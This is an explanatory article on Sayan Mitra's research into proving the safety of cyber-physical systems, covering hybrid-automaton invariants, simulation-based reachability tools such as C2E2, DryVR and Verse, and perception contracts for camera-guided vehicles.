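# Sayan Mitra's research on verifying autonomous and cyber-physical systems

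## Proving the safety of software that controls machines, to 2011

Sayan Mitra is a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who works on mathematically proving that software-controlled machines are safe. He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2007 under the computer scientist Nancy Lynch and joined Illinois in 2008. According to his Illinois ECE profile page, he became director of the university's Center for Autonomy in 2026. His 2021 textbook on the subject, *Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, began as course notes.

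A cyber-physical system is a physical process, such as a moving car, together with the software that controls it. Engineers gain confidence in such systems mostly by testing them. Each test follows one run from one starting state, which includes details such as position and speed. But a car can begin a manoeuvre from infinitely many combinations of position and speed, so a finite number of tests leaves almost all of them untried. Mitra's doctoral thesis, *A Verification Framework for Hybrid Systems* (2007), argued that testing and simulation alone cannot guarantee the absence of defects. Verification instead involves writing a mathematical model of the software and its surroundings, then proving that every run of the model meets the requirement. The guarantee applies to the real machine only if the machine behaves as the model does.

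### A thermostat as an example

Such a model has to join two kinds of mathematics, because temperatures and speeds change smoothly and obey differential equations, while software moves in steps. A model that combines continuous motion with discrete jumps, such as changes of control mode, is called a hybrid system. Mitra told Roehrs (2021), in *Mitra publishes new textbook on verification techniques*, that students usually learn only one kind of mathematics or the other, and that computer scientists are uncomfortable with differential equations while electrical engineers are nervous about logic and induction.

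A thermostat from the thesis, slightly simplified here, has both halves. Its state consists of the room temperature x and a mode, on or off. The temperature changes at the rate

- dx/dt = K(h − x) when the heater is on,
- dx/dt = −Kx when the heater is off.

K measures how quickly the room responds, and h is the temperature the room would approach if the heater stayed on forever. The heater turns on when x falls to a lower threshold and off when x rises to an upper one. Suppose K is 0.1 per hour, h is 30 °C and the thresholds are 18 °C and 22 °C. At 20 °C, the room warms at one degree an hour with the heater on and cools at two degrees an hour with it off. Suppose the room may start at any temperature from 19 to 21 °C, in either mode.

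A safety property requires that a system never enter a given set of bad states. Suppose the bad states for this thermostat are those below 15 °C or above 25 °C. The reachable set contains all states the system can get to from its allowed starting states, which here means every temperature from 18 to 22 °C in both modes. The system is safe if the reachable set contains no bad state. An over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones, can prove this without the exact set, provided it contains no bad state either. The range from 16 to 24 °C is such a set, so it proves the thermostat safe. The range from 14 to 24 °C is also an over-approximation, but it doesn't show whether the thermostat is safe, because it includes bad temperatures that the room may or may not be able to reach.

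An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. The usual way to prove one is by induction, which avoids following the runs one at a time. An invariant is inductive if it holds at the start and every step preserves it. For the condition that x lies between 18 and 22 °C, there are three things to check:

1. At the start, x is between 19 and 21 °C, so the condition holds.
2. During continuous motion with the heater on, x is below 30 °C and therefore rises, and the heater goes off when x gets to 22 °C. With the heater off, x falls, and the heater comes on at 18 °C. Neither stretch of motion leaves the range.
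3. At a switch the mode changes and the temperature does not. It is 18 or 22 °C before and after, and both values satisfy the condition.

These checks cover all the starting temperatures and an unlimited length of time, but they do not work for every true condition. For example, x never exceeds 25 °C, yet induction on that condition alone fails at the second check. If the room is at 24 °C with the heater on, the condition holds, but the temperature has already passed the switching point, so it climbs through 25 °C towards 30 °C. Although the thermostat never reaches that state, the condition does not exclude it. One has to prove the stronger condition, that x stays between 18 and 22 °C, and deduce the weaker one from it.

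### Why no algorithm can compute every reachable set

With one variable and two modes, the reachable set is easy to work out by hand. In general the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can give the right answer for every hybrid system. A 1995 paper by Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya made the limits clear. Mitra describes one class of hybrid systems for which an algorithm exists. Its variables are clocks that run at constant rates, a clock returns to zero when its rate changes, and no switching condition compares two clocks. Relaxing any one of these restrictions makes the problem undecidable.

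The standard argument uses Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every computer program whether it eventually stops. A continuous variable can store a whole number n as 1/2ⁿ. Suitable modes can halve the variable to add one to n, or double it to subtract one. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, with one mode of the hybrid system standing for "stopped". An algorithm that could always compute the reachable set would show whether the system ever enters that mode, and so would solve the halting problem.

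Proofs about particular systems are still possible, and there are two main ways to get them. One is to find an inductive invariant that excludes the bad states. The other is to have a computer calculate an over-approximation of the reachable set and refine it if it overlaps the bad states. In 2007 algorithms of the second kind existed for general hybrid systems, but Mitra considered them still hard to scale. He chose to use invariants, accepting less automation so that he could handle almost any hybrid system.

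### Hybrid input/output automata

Mitra worked in a framework that his supervisor, Lynch, had helped to create. Lynch, Segala and colleagues (1995), in *Hybrid I/O Automata*, proposed a model whose components communicate through shared variables and shared actions. Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager (2003) simplified it in a paper of the same title. A hybrid input/output automaton has variables, actions that label its jumps, and trajectories, which are stretches of continuous motion. A run alternates between jumps and trajectories. The automaton may allow several next moves without assigning them probabilities, in which case a proof has to cover them all.

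Some of the variables and actions are inputs or outputs, which let a modeller build a system from parts. The thermostat, for example, splits into a controller and a room. (Control engineers call the physical part the plant.) The room outputs the temperature and takes the heater setting as input, and the controller does the reverse. Composition connects each output to the input of the same name, and the result is again an automaton.

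A property proved for one automaton still holds after that automaton is composed with others, as Donzé and Frehse explain in *Modular, Hierarchical Models of Control Systems in SpaceEx*. A safety proof for a system with a loosely described component also remains valid when an engineer substitutes a specific component that implements the description. One automaton implements another if every externally visible behaviour of the first is also possible for the second.

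### The model helicopter

Mitra, Wang, Lynch and Feron (2003), in *Safety Verification of Model Helicopter Controller Using Hybrid Input/Output Automata*, applied the framework to a laboratory helicopter from the manufacturer Quanser. Two rotors sit at the ends of a frame, and the frame hangs from a long pivoting arm. A user controls the rotors with a joystick or a program. The proof, which Mitra sets out in full in the thesis, concerns the pitch angle θ. Its equation of motion is

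d²θ/dt² = u − Ω² cos θ,

where u is the net input to the rotors and Ω is a constant of the apparatus. The safety property is that θ stays between θ_min and θ_max. Above that range the arm strains its joint, and below it the frame hits the ground.

The team designed a supervisor, a program that passes the user's commands to the rotors but overrides any that could lead to an unsafe angle. It receives sensor readings of angle and velocity only at fixed intervals, and these contain errors up to a known bound. Each command also waits in a queue before it affects the rotors, so the helicopter keeps following the user's earlier commands for a while after the supervisor steps in.

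The safe range of angles is not an inductive invariant. A helicopter just below θ_max and rising fast is inside the range but about to leave it. The invariant therefore has to limit velocity as well as angle. For upward motion at velocity ω, the limit is

ω² ≤ 2(Ω² cos θ_max − u_min)(θ_max − θ),

and there is a corresponding limit for downward motion. This is the familiar rule for stopping distances. The first bracket is the deceleration that the strongest downward command, u_min, is sure to produce (u_min is negative, so subtracting it makes the bracket larger). The second is the angle still available for stopping. Mitra and his co-authors call the set of states within these limits C.

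The switching rule comes from working backwards from C. A smaller region, R, contains the states from which the helicopter stays in C for the length of the actuator delay, whatever the user does. A region U contains the sensor readings for which the helicopter is guaranteed to stay in R until the next reading. The user keeps control while the readings are in U. When they leave U, the supervisor takes over, and it returns control only in a still smaller region, so that control does not switch rapidly back and forth between user and supervisor.

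The proof then has three cases. While the user is in control, the state stays in R. Just after a takeover, while old commands are still in the queue, a calculation with the worst possible commands shows that the state cannot leave C. After that, the rotors receive the supervisor's commands, and everywhere on the boundary of C the state moves inwards or, at worst, along the edge. One corner needs a separate calculation. The third case requires only the direction given by the differential equation at the boundary, not its solution. Twelve intermediate invariants and five lemmas lead to the theorem that every reachable state lies in C.

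The model represents the user as an automaton that may issue any permitted command at any reading, so the theorem covers careless beginners and faulty programs. It also holds for any parameter values that satisfy a few inequalities, one of which limits how far the helicopter can move between readings. But the theorem applies to a model that assumes roll and yaw stay at zero, sensor errors stay within their bounds and the delay is constant. Someone would have to check each assumption on the apparatus.

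### The 2007 thesis

The thesis also deals with stability, the requirement that a system settle towards a desired state. A system that switches between modes can fail to settle even if each mode would settle on its own. João Hespanha and Stephen Morse had shown in 1999 that switching slowly enough prevents this. Their argument uses Lyapunov functions, which measure distance from the desired state and shrink as a stable system runs. If each mode has such a function V that shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and each switch multiplies V by at most μ, then after time T and N switches, V is at most μᴺe^(−2λT) times its starting value.

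The system has average dwell time τ if N is never more than N₀ + T/τ, for some constant N₀. It may switch rapidly for a while, but in the long run it averages at most one switch every τ units of time. Substituting this bound into the previous one shows that V goes to zero if τ is greater than ln μ/(2λ). For example, if V shrinks as e^(−t) between switches, with t in seconds, and each switch at most doubles it, an average dwell time of more than about 0.7 seconds is enough.

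The remaining task was to prove that a particular piece of software switches that slowly. In 2004, Mitra and Liberzon's *Stability of Hybrid Automata with Average Dwell Time* turned this into a question about invariants. In the thesis version, extra variables track the switches and the elapsed time, and the dwell-time property holds exactly when the enlarged automaton has a certain invariant. A second method, developed with Liberzon and Lynch, uses optimisation to search for a cycle of modes that switches too often. Mitra tried it on a thermostat that spends at least 40 units of time off and 15 on. The search found a violation for a proposed dwell time of 28 but none for 27. This agrees with a hand calculation, since two switches in 55 units average one every 27.5 units.

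The thesis also extends the framework to probabilistic systems, in which a message may arrive late or a processor may fail with some known probability. Requiring one such system to implement another exactly is too strict, because a tiny change in a probability breaks the relation. For systems that move only in discrete steps, Mitra therefore defined approximate implementation, which requires every probability distribution over the first system's visible behaviour to be within a distance ε of one that the second can produce. He also gave a method for proving that this relation holds, again by induction.

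Mitra's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2009 paper with Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Richard Murray and Andrew Lamperski on verifying a controller for an autonomous vehicle. It also lists papers from 2010 and 2011 with Kyoung-Dae Kim and P. R. Kumar on computing reachable sets for a class of linear hybrid systems. Shortly afterward, his group began to compute proofs from simulations.

Mitra, with Myla Archer and others, had already written programs for PVS, an interactive theorem prover, that carried out many of the routine steps in the invariant proofs. They could check an invariant but not find one. According to the thesis, the user has to supply the inductive properties, which usually takes some understanding of how the system behaves. For the helicopter, this meant working out C and the regions inside it by hand.

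## Turning simulations into proofs, 2012 to 2023

After the thesis, Mitra's group turned to simulation to find proofs that a computer could produce without an invariant from the user. A simulated run covers only one starting state, but physical motion is continuous, so runs that start close together usually stay close for a while. With a calculated bound on how far apart they may drift, a single simulation covers all the runs that start near it, and a finite number of simulations can cover every starting state.

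Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, built a verification method on this idea. Their name for the bound on drift is a discrepancy function, written β. For any two runs, starting at x and y, it has two properties:

- The distance between the runs at time t is never more than β(x, y, t).
- For any fixed t, β(x, y, t) goes to zero as y approaches x.

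### The algorithm

The user supplies a model, a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a time limit. A ball of radius δ contains every state within distance δ of its centre. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Cover the starting set with balls. One large ball is enough to begin with.
2. Simulate the system from the centre of each ball up to the time limit.
3. Widen each run, at every moment, by the largest value of β between the centre and any other state in the ball. This gives a reachtube, which contains every run that starts in the ball.
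4. Compare the reachtube with the unsafe set. If they do not overlap, the ball is safe and needs no more work. If the simulated run itself enters the unsafe set, stop and return "unsafe", with that run as the counterexample. If only the widened part overlaps, the result is inconclusive, so replace the ball with smaller ones and go back to step 2.
5. When no balls are left, return "safe".

Computer simulations have small numerical errors, so the method requires a solver that returns a small box containing the true state at each time. The method adds the size of the box to the widening.

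In a simple example, a variable x obeys dx/dt = −x and starts from 0.9 to 1.1. The system is unsafe if x is at least 0.6 at time 1. A ball of radius 0.1 around 1 covers the starting set, and the simulation from x = 1 ends at e⁻¹, or about 0.368.

A crude discrepancy function comes from the Lipschitz constant L, a number such that the rates of change at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. The distance between two runs then grows by a factor of at most e^(Lt) by time t. Here L is 1, so an initial distance of 0.1 becomes at most 0.272 at time 1, and the reachtube extends up to 0.640. The result is inconclusive because the reachtube extends above 0.6, although the simulated run is well below it.

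The algorithm splits the ball into two of radius 0.05, centred on 0.95 and 1.05. The run from 1.05 ends at 0.386 and the widening is now 0.136, so the top of its reachtube is about 0.522. The other reachtube is lower. Neither reachtube touches the unsafe set, so the system is safe.

The runs of this system move closer together, and the distance between them is exactly the initial distance times e^(−t). With this as the discrepancy function, the original ball widens by only 0.037, to 0.405, and needs no split. The difference matters more over longer times. If the deadline were at time 10, the Lipschitz bound would multiply every radius by about 22,000, and repeated halving would end with 4,096 balls, while the exact function would still need only one.

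### What the answers guarantee

The algorithm is sound. Every run from the starting set lies inside some reachtube, so if no reachtube touches the unsafe set, no run does. When the algorithm answers "unsafe", it also gives a run that enters the unsafe set.

It is also relatively complete, meaning it always finishes unless the case is borderline. As the balls shrink, β shrinks too, and the reachtubes get as close to the true runs as necessary. If the system is safe with some margin, however small, the reachtubes eventually fit inside the margin. Without a margin, the splitting may go on forever. Suppose the unsafe set in the example were every value above 1.1/e, the highest value x can have at time 1. The system would be safe, but with the Lipschitz bound the topmost reachtube would always extend slightly into the unsafe set. Since the general problem is undecidable, no method could avoid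 all such failures.

Both guarantees stop at the time limit. An inductive invariant, by contrast, holds for as long as the system runs.

### Computing the discrepancy function

In the 2013 method, users had to annotate each mode of the model with a discrepancy function. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, removed this burden for models with known equations. Their algorithm divides the simulated run into short time steps and does three things in each:

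1. It uses the Lipschitz constant to find a rough region S that contains all the neighbouring runs during that step. Over such a short time the crude bound does little harm.
2. It calculates the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of the rates of change, at the centre of S. The largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is the fastest rate at which runs near the centre can separate.
3. It adds an allowance for how much the Jacobian varies within S. The total, b, limits the rate of separation everywhere in S.

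If y is the difference between two runs, then d|y|²/dt ≤ 2b|y|². The distance therefore grows by a factor of at most e^(bτ) over a step of length τ, and the discrepancy function multiplies these factors together. When b is negative, the reachtube narrows. For dx/dt = −x, the Jacobian is −1 everywhere, so the algorithm finds the exact discrepancy function.

The choice of coordinates also affects the bound. In the system dx₁/dt = 3x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁, every run follows an ellipse, and two runs never drift far apart. Yet b is 1, so the bound grows as eᵗ. Fan and Mitra added a change of coordinates that turns the ellipses into circles. The bound then stays at √3 times the initial distance. For a robot arm with four variables, this step reduced the number of simulations from 1,159 to 81.

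The robot arm example also shows that a proof takes more simulations when the margin of safety is smaller. With a fixed starting set, five simulations were enough to prove that the arm's angle never exceeds 3 within 10 seconds. Proving a limit of 2.17 took 29 simulations, and 2.15 took 161. The arm was unsafe with a limit of 2.14.

Larger starting sets also require more simulations. For a fixed-wing drone with seven variables, one simulation was enough for a starting set of diameter 20. A diameter of 40 took 257 simulations, and a diameter of 50 took 24,001 and about 25 minutes. The number of variables can be an even bigger problem, because halving a box in each of n directions produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes, or about 268 million for 28 variables. Fan and Mitra did verify a 28-variable linear helicopter model (unrelated to the laboratory helicopter) with 585 simulations in 67.7 seconds, which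 is possible only if most directions need no splitting. Two rival tools, Flow* and HyCreate, had not finished after 30 minutes, though they required less information from the user. The prototype took its simulation error from Matlab's ordinary solver, so its proofs depend on that error figure being correct.

Huang and Mitra had proposed a way to bound the growth for systems made of interacting parts. Their method finds a discrepancy function for each part and combines them in a small model with one variable per part. Simulating the small model gives a discrepancy function for the whole system. Gudeman (2014) reports in *Mitra develops verification tool for trustworthy cyber-physical systems* that the group was applying this kind of decomposition to models of pacemakers and heart tissue. The group had also worked with NASA to prove that software for planes landing side by side sounds an alarm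 before the planes get too close.

External inputs caused a different problem. An input such as a voltage pulse can be unstable, so the bounds grow very large if the model treats it as another state variable. *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the same input signal for every run. The runs then differ only because of their starting states, which makes the bounds much tighter. The group used this method to verify circuit models with more than a hundred logarithmic and exponential terms, but each proof covers only the chosen input signal.

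### The powertrain benchmark

C2E2 was the group's main tool for models with known equations. It extends the algorithm to hybrid systems. When a reachtube overlaps the condition for a mode switch, the overlapping part becomes a starting set for the next mode. Because the reachtube is an over-approximation, some of these switches may be impossible in reality, and the tool has to track them.

In 2015 Duggirala, Fan and colleagues, in *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, verified an engine-control model using C2E2 with automatic discrepancy functions. The model came from a suite that Toyota had published as a challenge to researchers, and to the group's knowledge it was the first in the suite to be verified. A companion paper, *Progress on Powertrain Verification Challenge with C2E2* (2015), describes the model as one of the easier ones in the suite, though still challenging. The group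 had to translate the model into another format and write the drivers' behaviour as state machines.

In *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark* (2017), Roohi, Wang and colleagues later applied statistical methods to the most complicated model in the suite. Their result covers at least 98% of the possible initial conditions, but not all.

### Learning from a black-box simulator

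Carmakers often have no clean equations for a vehicle, only a simulator made of code, diagrams and lookup tables. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) presented a tool for this situation in *DRYVR*. The tool, usually written DryVR, treats the motion in each mode as a black box. The user describes the mode switches with a graph showing which mode can follow which, and after how long.

DryVR looks for a discrepancy function of the form

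|x − y| K e^(γt),

where |x − y| is the distance between the two starting states, and K and γ are constants to be found. Divide the later distance between two runs by their initial distance, and call the ratio r. Taking logarithms turns the requirement into

ln r ≤ γt + ln K.

Each pair of runs and each time t gives a point on a graph of ln r against t. The task is to find a linear separator, the paper's term for a straight line that lies on or above all the points. DryVR picks random starting states, simulates the system from each one, and uses linear programming to choose the line that is lowest at the end of the time period.

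Only this step is probabilistic. A pair of runs that DryVR never sampled might give a point above the line. According to the paper, if at least (1/ε) ln(1/δ) points are drawn independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the line fails for less than a fraction ε of points. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this means 691 points. In tests on dozens of modes, functions learned from more than 20 runs were correct for over 99.9% of the points in 1,000 new runs.

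If the learned functions are true discrepancy functions for every mode, the soundness theorem guarantees that the answers "safe" and "unsafe" are correct. A line that fails for even a tiny fraction of points does not meet this condition, so the two results together do not show that the system is safe with probability 1 − δ.

The team tested DryVR on a powertrain model, an automatic transmission and several car manoeuvres. The powertrain model had four modes and was more complete than the one C2E2 had verified. Its air-fuel ratio had to settle within a narrow range after four seconds in normal or power-up mode. For each car, the team mainly tracked position and velocity along and across the road. A manoeuvre was unsafe if two cars came within two units of each other in both directions. The unsafe cases the team reported began from different positions.

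| Scenario | Steps and switches in the graph | Time for a safe case | Time for an unsafe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powertrain | 5 and 6 | 217.4 s | – |
| Automatic transmission | 4 and 3 | 109.2 s | – |
| One car merges behind another | 7 and 7 | 55.0 s | 38.7 s |
| One car overtakes another | 12 and 13 | 208.4 s | 152.5 s |
| One car overtakes, with a third car ahead | 6 and 5 | 197.6 s | 21.3 s |

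These analyses covered 50 to 80 seconds of driving. The paper also gives a condition under which safety for one pass through the graph implies safety for any number of passes, which in some cases removes the time limit.

In *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017), Fan, Qi and Mitra used DryVR to measure risk in emergency braking. Two cars travel at 30 m/s, and the one in front brakes. They divided the possible gaps (40 to 50 m) and reaction times (0.7 to 2.4 s) into 170 combinations of small ranges. For each, DryVR either proved that there would be no collision or calculated an upper limit on the impact speed. With a gap of 40 to 41 m and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 s, the limit was 17.5 m/s. Weighting the limits by the probability of each combination gave an average of 2.86 m/s. This average depends on the assumed probabilities and on treating gap and reaction time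 as independent.

DryVR also assumes that the simulator is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state always gives the same run. Mitra's *Towards Continuous Assurance for Autonomy Software* casts doubt on this assumption for larger simulators. His project set up automated testing for an autonomous car-racing competition and found that communication delays and the physics simulation could significantly change the outcome of a test. If two runs from the same state can differ, no discrepancy function exists, because it would have to be zero when the starting distance is zero.

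Mitra and Viswanathan founded a start-up, Rational CyPhy, to bring these methods to the car industry. The National Science Foundation gave them $150,000 for the research (Nash 2016, *Prof. Sayan Mitra is making a difference*). By 2020 Mitra was also working with industrial partners on aircraft control. The project targeted "gray-box" systems, in which engineers know part of the structure and have to approximate the rest from data (Roehrs 2020, *Mitra contributes to aircraft research controls*).

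### A spacecraft rendezvous

In *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission (Experience Report)* (2017), Chan and Mitra studied a 500 kg spacecraft approaching a passive target in orbit. The model has four variables for position and velocity, or six when it includes the thrusters. It has three modes: one for distances above 100 m, one for shorter distances, and a passive mode in which the thrusters have failed. During the close approach, the spacecraft must stay within a cone in front of the target and move slower than 5 cm/s. In passive mode, it must drift past the target without colliding.

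The passive mode's equations are ill-conditioned because they combine very large and very small coefficients, which can make C2E2's discrepancy function grow very large. Chan and Mitra therefore wrote SDVTool, a separate program for linear models that uses a method by Duggirala and Viswanathan instead of discrepancy functions. For a linear system with n variables, the method needs only n + 1 simulated runs, one from the centre of the starting set and one from a point displaced in each of n directions. Any other starting state is a combination of these starting points, and its run is the same combination of the simulated runs. SDVTool can thus compute the reachable states directly, although it still over-approximates them when the mode changes.

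The spacecraft started about 1 km from the target, with an uncertainty of 25 m in each direction. SDVTool took 30 seconds to 10 minutes to check 12 requirements together over a mission of about 4.5 hours. C2E2 took 5 to 10 minutes for each requirement on a nonlinear version.

The proofs apply only under narrow conditions. Each assumes that any thruster failure happens within a known window of at most five minutes, because a longer window makes the starting set for the passive mode too large. The target's collision zone is also a box with a radius of only 0.1 m, while real satellites measure from about 1 to 100 m. Chan and Mitra note that a reasonably larger zone would violate the safety requirement.

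### Several agents at once

Traffic adds another source of growth, because N vehicles with three modes each have 3ᴺ combinations of modes, and most tools require the user to write out the combined system. *Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a Python library that builds this system automatically from a set of agents, a map and a sensor function. Each agent, such as a car or drone, has a simulator for its motion and a short Python program for its decisions. The map defines the tracks that agents can follow and which track changes are allowed. The sensor function determines what information each agent receives about the others.

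Verse turns the "if" statements in the decision programs into conditions for mode switches. It then builds a tree, starting from the agents' initial states and modes. At each step, it calculates the reachable states over a short time and checks which conditions they could satisfy. Every possible switch starts a new branch, and Verse checks the safety requirements on each branch. The tree omits combinations of modes that never occur.

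In one test, Verse analysed seven cars on a five-lane road, with 37 mode changes, in 322.7 seconds. In another, it found that three cars were safe on a straight road, but it found a possible violation when a one-line change replaced the map with a curved one. Sensors can include bounded noise, such as an error of up to 0.5 m in the positions of other cars. Verse then allows a mode change wherever some reading within that range could trigger it. The analysis covers a limited time, and when it uses DryVR to analyse the motion, it also depends on the learned discrepancy functions.

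In *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) later proved that the runs of a scenario correspond exactly to those of the hybrid system that Verse builds from it. They also measured how much precision Verse gives up for speed by comparing it with JuliaReach, which describes reachable sets more precisely but needs the full combined system. In their test, vehicles in a line brake one after another, and the true smallest gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 m.

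| Vehicles | Mode combinations Verse visited | Verse time | JuliaReach time | Gap proved by Verse | Gap proved by JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 1.84 s | 77.5 s | 11.13 m | 11.88 m |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 6.22 s | 242.6 s | 7.70 m | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 21.50 s | 446.8 s | 4.26 m | 11.97 m |

Verse stores reachable sets as boxes, which do not record how one variable depends on another. Uncertainty about when one vehicle brakes therefore passes to the vehicle behind it and accumulates down the line. All the cases were still safe because the required gap was 1 m, but a longer line or a stricter requirement could produce a false alarm.

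Verse's sensors are also simpler than real ones. A fixed error range suits some instruments, but the errors of a camera and neural network depend on the vehicle's position, the light and the weather.

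## How much camera error a controller can tolerate, 2022 to 2025

The methods described so far need a model of the whole system, including its sensors. For a car that steers by camera, the model would have to specify which images the camera could produce from each position, which is impossible because there are countless such images. Simulation-based proofs also require runs that start close together to stay close, but a slight change in an image can sharply change a neural network's output.

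Tools that verify neural networks in isolation do not solve the problem. They typically prove that a network's output stays nearly the same when the pixels of a given image change slightly, which does not show that the output was correct. The networks that process real camera images are also usually too large for these tools.

From 2022, Mitra's group worked backwards from the controller instead. It first assumed that the perception module, which estimates the system's state from camera images, was always correct, and proved an invariant for the controller under that assumption. It then calculated how wrong an estimate could be before the controller, acting on it, would break the invariant. This step needed only the controller's program and the vehicle's equations of motion. Finally, the group ran the perception network on many images for which the true values were known and checked whether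 its errors were within that limit.

### A simple example

The following example is only an illustration. A car is d metres from the centre of its lane, and the perception module estimates this offset as e. At each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimate, so the new offset is

d′ = d − 0.5e.

The invariant requires |d′| to be at most max(|d|, r), for some small constant r, so the car may move farther from the centre only if it stays within r of it.

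At d = 1, any estimate from 0 to 4 m works. The correct estimate is 1 m, so the module can overestimate by 3 m but underestimate by only 1 m. At d = 0, the tolerance is much smaller. If r = 0, only e = 0 works, and no camera is that accurate. If r = 0.1, any estimate between −0.2 and 0.2 works.

### Approximate abstractions of perception

In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues applied this approach to a simulated electric car in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image. Further software then estimates the car's offset d and its heading error ψ, the angle between the car and the lane. The controller sets the steering angle to

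δ = ψ + arctan(Kd/v),

up to a limit of 0.61 radians (35 degrees) either way, where v is the speed and K is a constant.

The invariant uses the Lyapunov function V = √(d² + ψ²), which is zero when the car is centred and aligned with the lane. V must never increase. The team divided the possible offsets and headings into a grid and did the following for each cell:

1. Run LaneNet on simulated images from the cell, and fit a linear function that predicts the estimate from the ground truth. This accounts for any consistent bias.
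2. Use an optimisation program to find the shortest distance from this prediction to an estimate that would make V increase.
3. Draw a ball around the prediction, with a radius just under that distance.

The team calls this set of balls an approximate abstraction of perception. If every estimate lies inside its ball, the controller preserves the invariant. The team confirmed this for the controller's C code with CBMC, a program verifier. But some of LaneNet's estimates fell outside the balls, so the proof did not apply to the actual car. The team therefore measured precision, the share of estimates from new images that fell inside the balls. They used at least 300 images per cell, enough to say with 90% confidence that a cell's true precision is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured figure.

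With the finest grid, of 160 cells, precision was above 90% in several cells. It was close to zero near the lane centre, for the same reason that only a perfect estimate works at d = 0 when r = 0. A looser invariant, which only required V to stay at or below 1.27, fixed this problem. Precision remained low where the car was far from the centre and pointing away from it, and there the danger was real. A simulated farm robot showed the same overall pattern with the original kind of invariant.

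Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating precision as the probability that the system is safe. They sampled positions and lighting evenly, while a real car would meet some conditions much more often than others.

### Perception contracts

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) generalized this idea in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. A perception contract is a condition on pairs of ground truth and estimate under which the controller still preserves its invariant. The set of pairs that satisfy it can have a much more complicated shape than a ball.

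A contract has to work for every state that has the given ground truth and satisfies the invariant, not just the car's current state. In one simulated image, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet detects only two lanes and the software places the car in the left one. This mistake breaks the invariant at higher speed but not at low speed, so the contract rejects the estimate even when the car is going slowly.

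The main theorem is that the real system is safe if four conditions hold:

1. The mathematical model of the environment, which includes the vehicle's motion, allows everything that the real environment can do.
2. With perfect perception, the controller and the model preserve an invariant that excludes the unsafe states.
3. Whenever the contract accepts an estimate, the controller preserves the invariant by acting on it.
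4. In every state that the real system can reach, the camera and network produce an estimate that the contract accepts.

The proof is by induction. If the invariant holds before a step, the contract accepts the estimate, so the controller's action preserves the invariant. The model allows the real environment's next move, so the invariant still holds after it. The second and third conditions can be proved mathematically, but the first and fourth are claims about the real world. Astorga and colleagues write that nobody can formally prove the fourth, because there is no formal description of which images correspond to which ground truth. They propose extensive testing instead.

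They also wrote a program, Perceptor, that builds contracts from data. It runs the network on images with known ground truth and keeps the harmless estimates, those that preserve the invariant, as positive examples. Two components then take turns:

1. A learner builds a decision tree that accepts all the positive examples and rejects any negative examples found so far.
2. A solver called Gurobi looks for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the pair becomes a negative example and the learner tries again. If there are none, the tree is a valid contract.

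Each branching point in the tree compares a sum or difference of the variables with a constant. One contract, for a car 0.6 to 1.2 m left of centre and pointing back towards it, adds the offset error in metres to the heading error in radians. If the total is below 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. Between 0.163 and 0.415 a different condition applies, and at 0.415 or above the estimate violates the contract. The total has no lower limit. An offset error that lowers it makes the car steer harder towards the centre, much like an overestimate in the simple example.

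The solver, Gurobi, approximates trigonometric functions, so it sometimes returns pairs that the tree rejects. A second solver, Z3, identifies these false alarms. If Gurobi finds only false alarms, Perceptor accepts the contract, although Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that this does not technically prove it safe.

### Lane-tracking and crop-robot results

For the lane-tracking car, the team collected 24,144 pairs of ground truth and estimate from simulated images of roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They divided the offsets and headings into 40 regions and looked for a contract in each. The invariant had the same form as in the simple example, with V in place of |d| and r set to 0 or 1. V was at most about 1.23 at the start, so either version of the invariant would keep the car within about 1.23 m of the centre of the lane, whose edge was 2 m away.

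The second system was a robot that drives between crop rows 0.76 m apart and uses a different network and controller. It supplied 7,733 pairs in 25 regions.

The team called a region safe if every training estimate in it preserved the invariant, and unsafe otherwise. In an unsafe region, a contract had to accept only the estimates that preserved the invariant. Two-feature contracts used only the errors in offset and heading. Four-feature contracts used the true and estimated values of both separately, so the tolerable error could vary within a region.

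| System | Features | Contracts found, safe regions | Contracts found, unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 2.8 m/s, r = 0 | 2 | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, r = 0 | 4 | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, r = 1 | 2 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, r = 1 | 4 | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, r = 1 | 2 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, r = 1 | 4 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
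| Crop robot, r = 1 | 2 | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 |
| Crop robot, r = 1 | 4 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 |

Astorga and colleagues write that the four-feature method found contracts in all 30 safe regions at constant speed, but their results table lists 26. The table is probably right, because a later comparison in the paper gives a total of 33 for safe and unsafe regions together.

Raising r from 0 to 1 made eight more regions safe, because small errors near the lane centre no longer counted as violations. Ten of the regions the team tested remained unsafe. When the car is at the edge of the lane and facing away from the centre, LaneNet often fails and the controller steers the car off the road.

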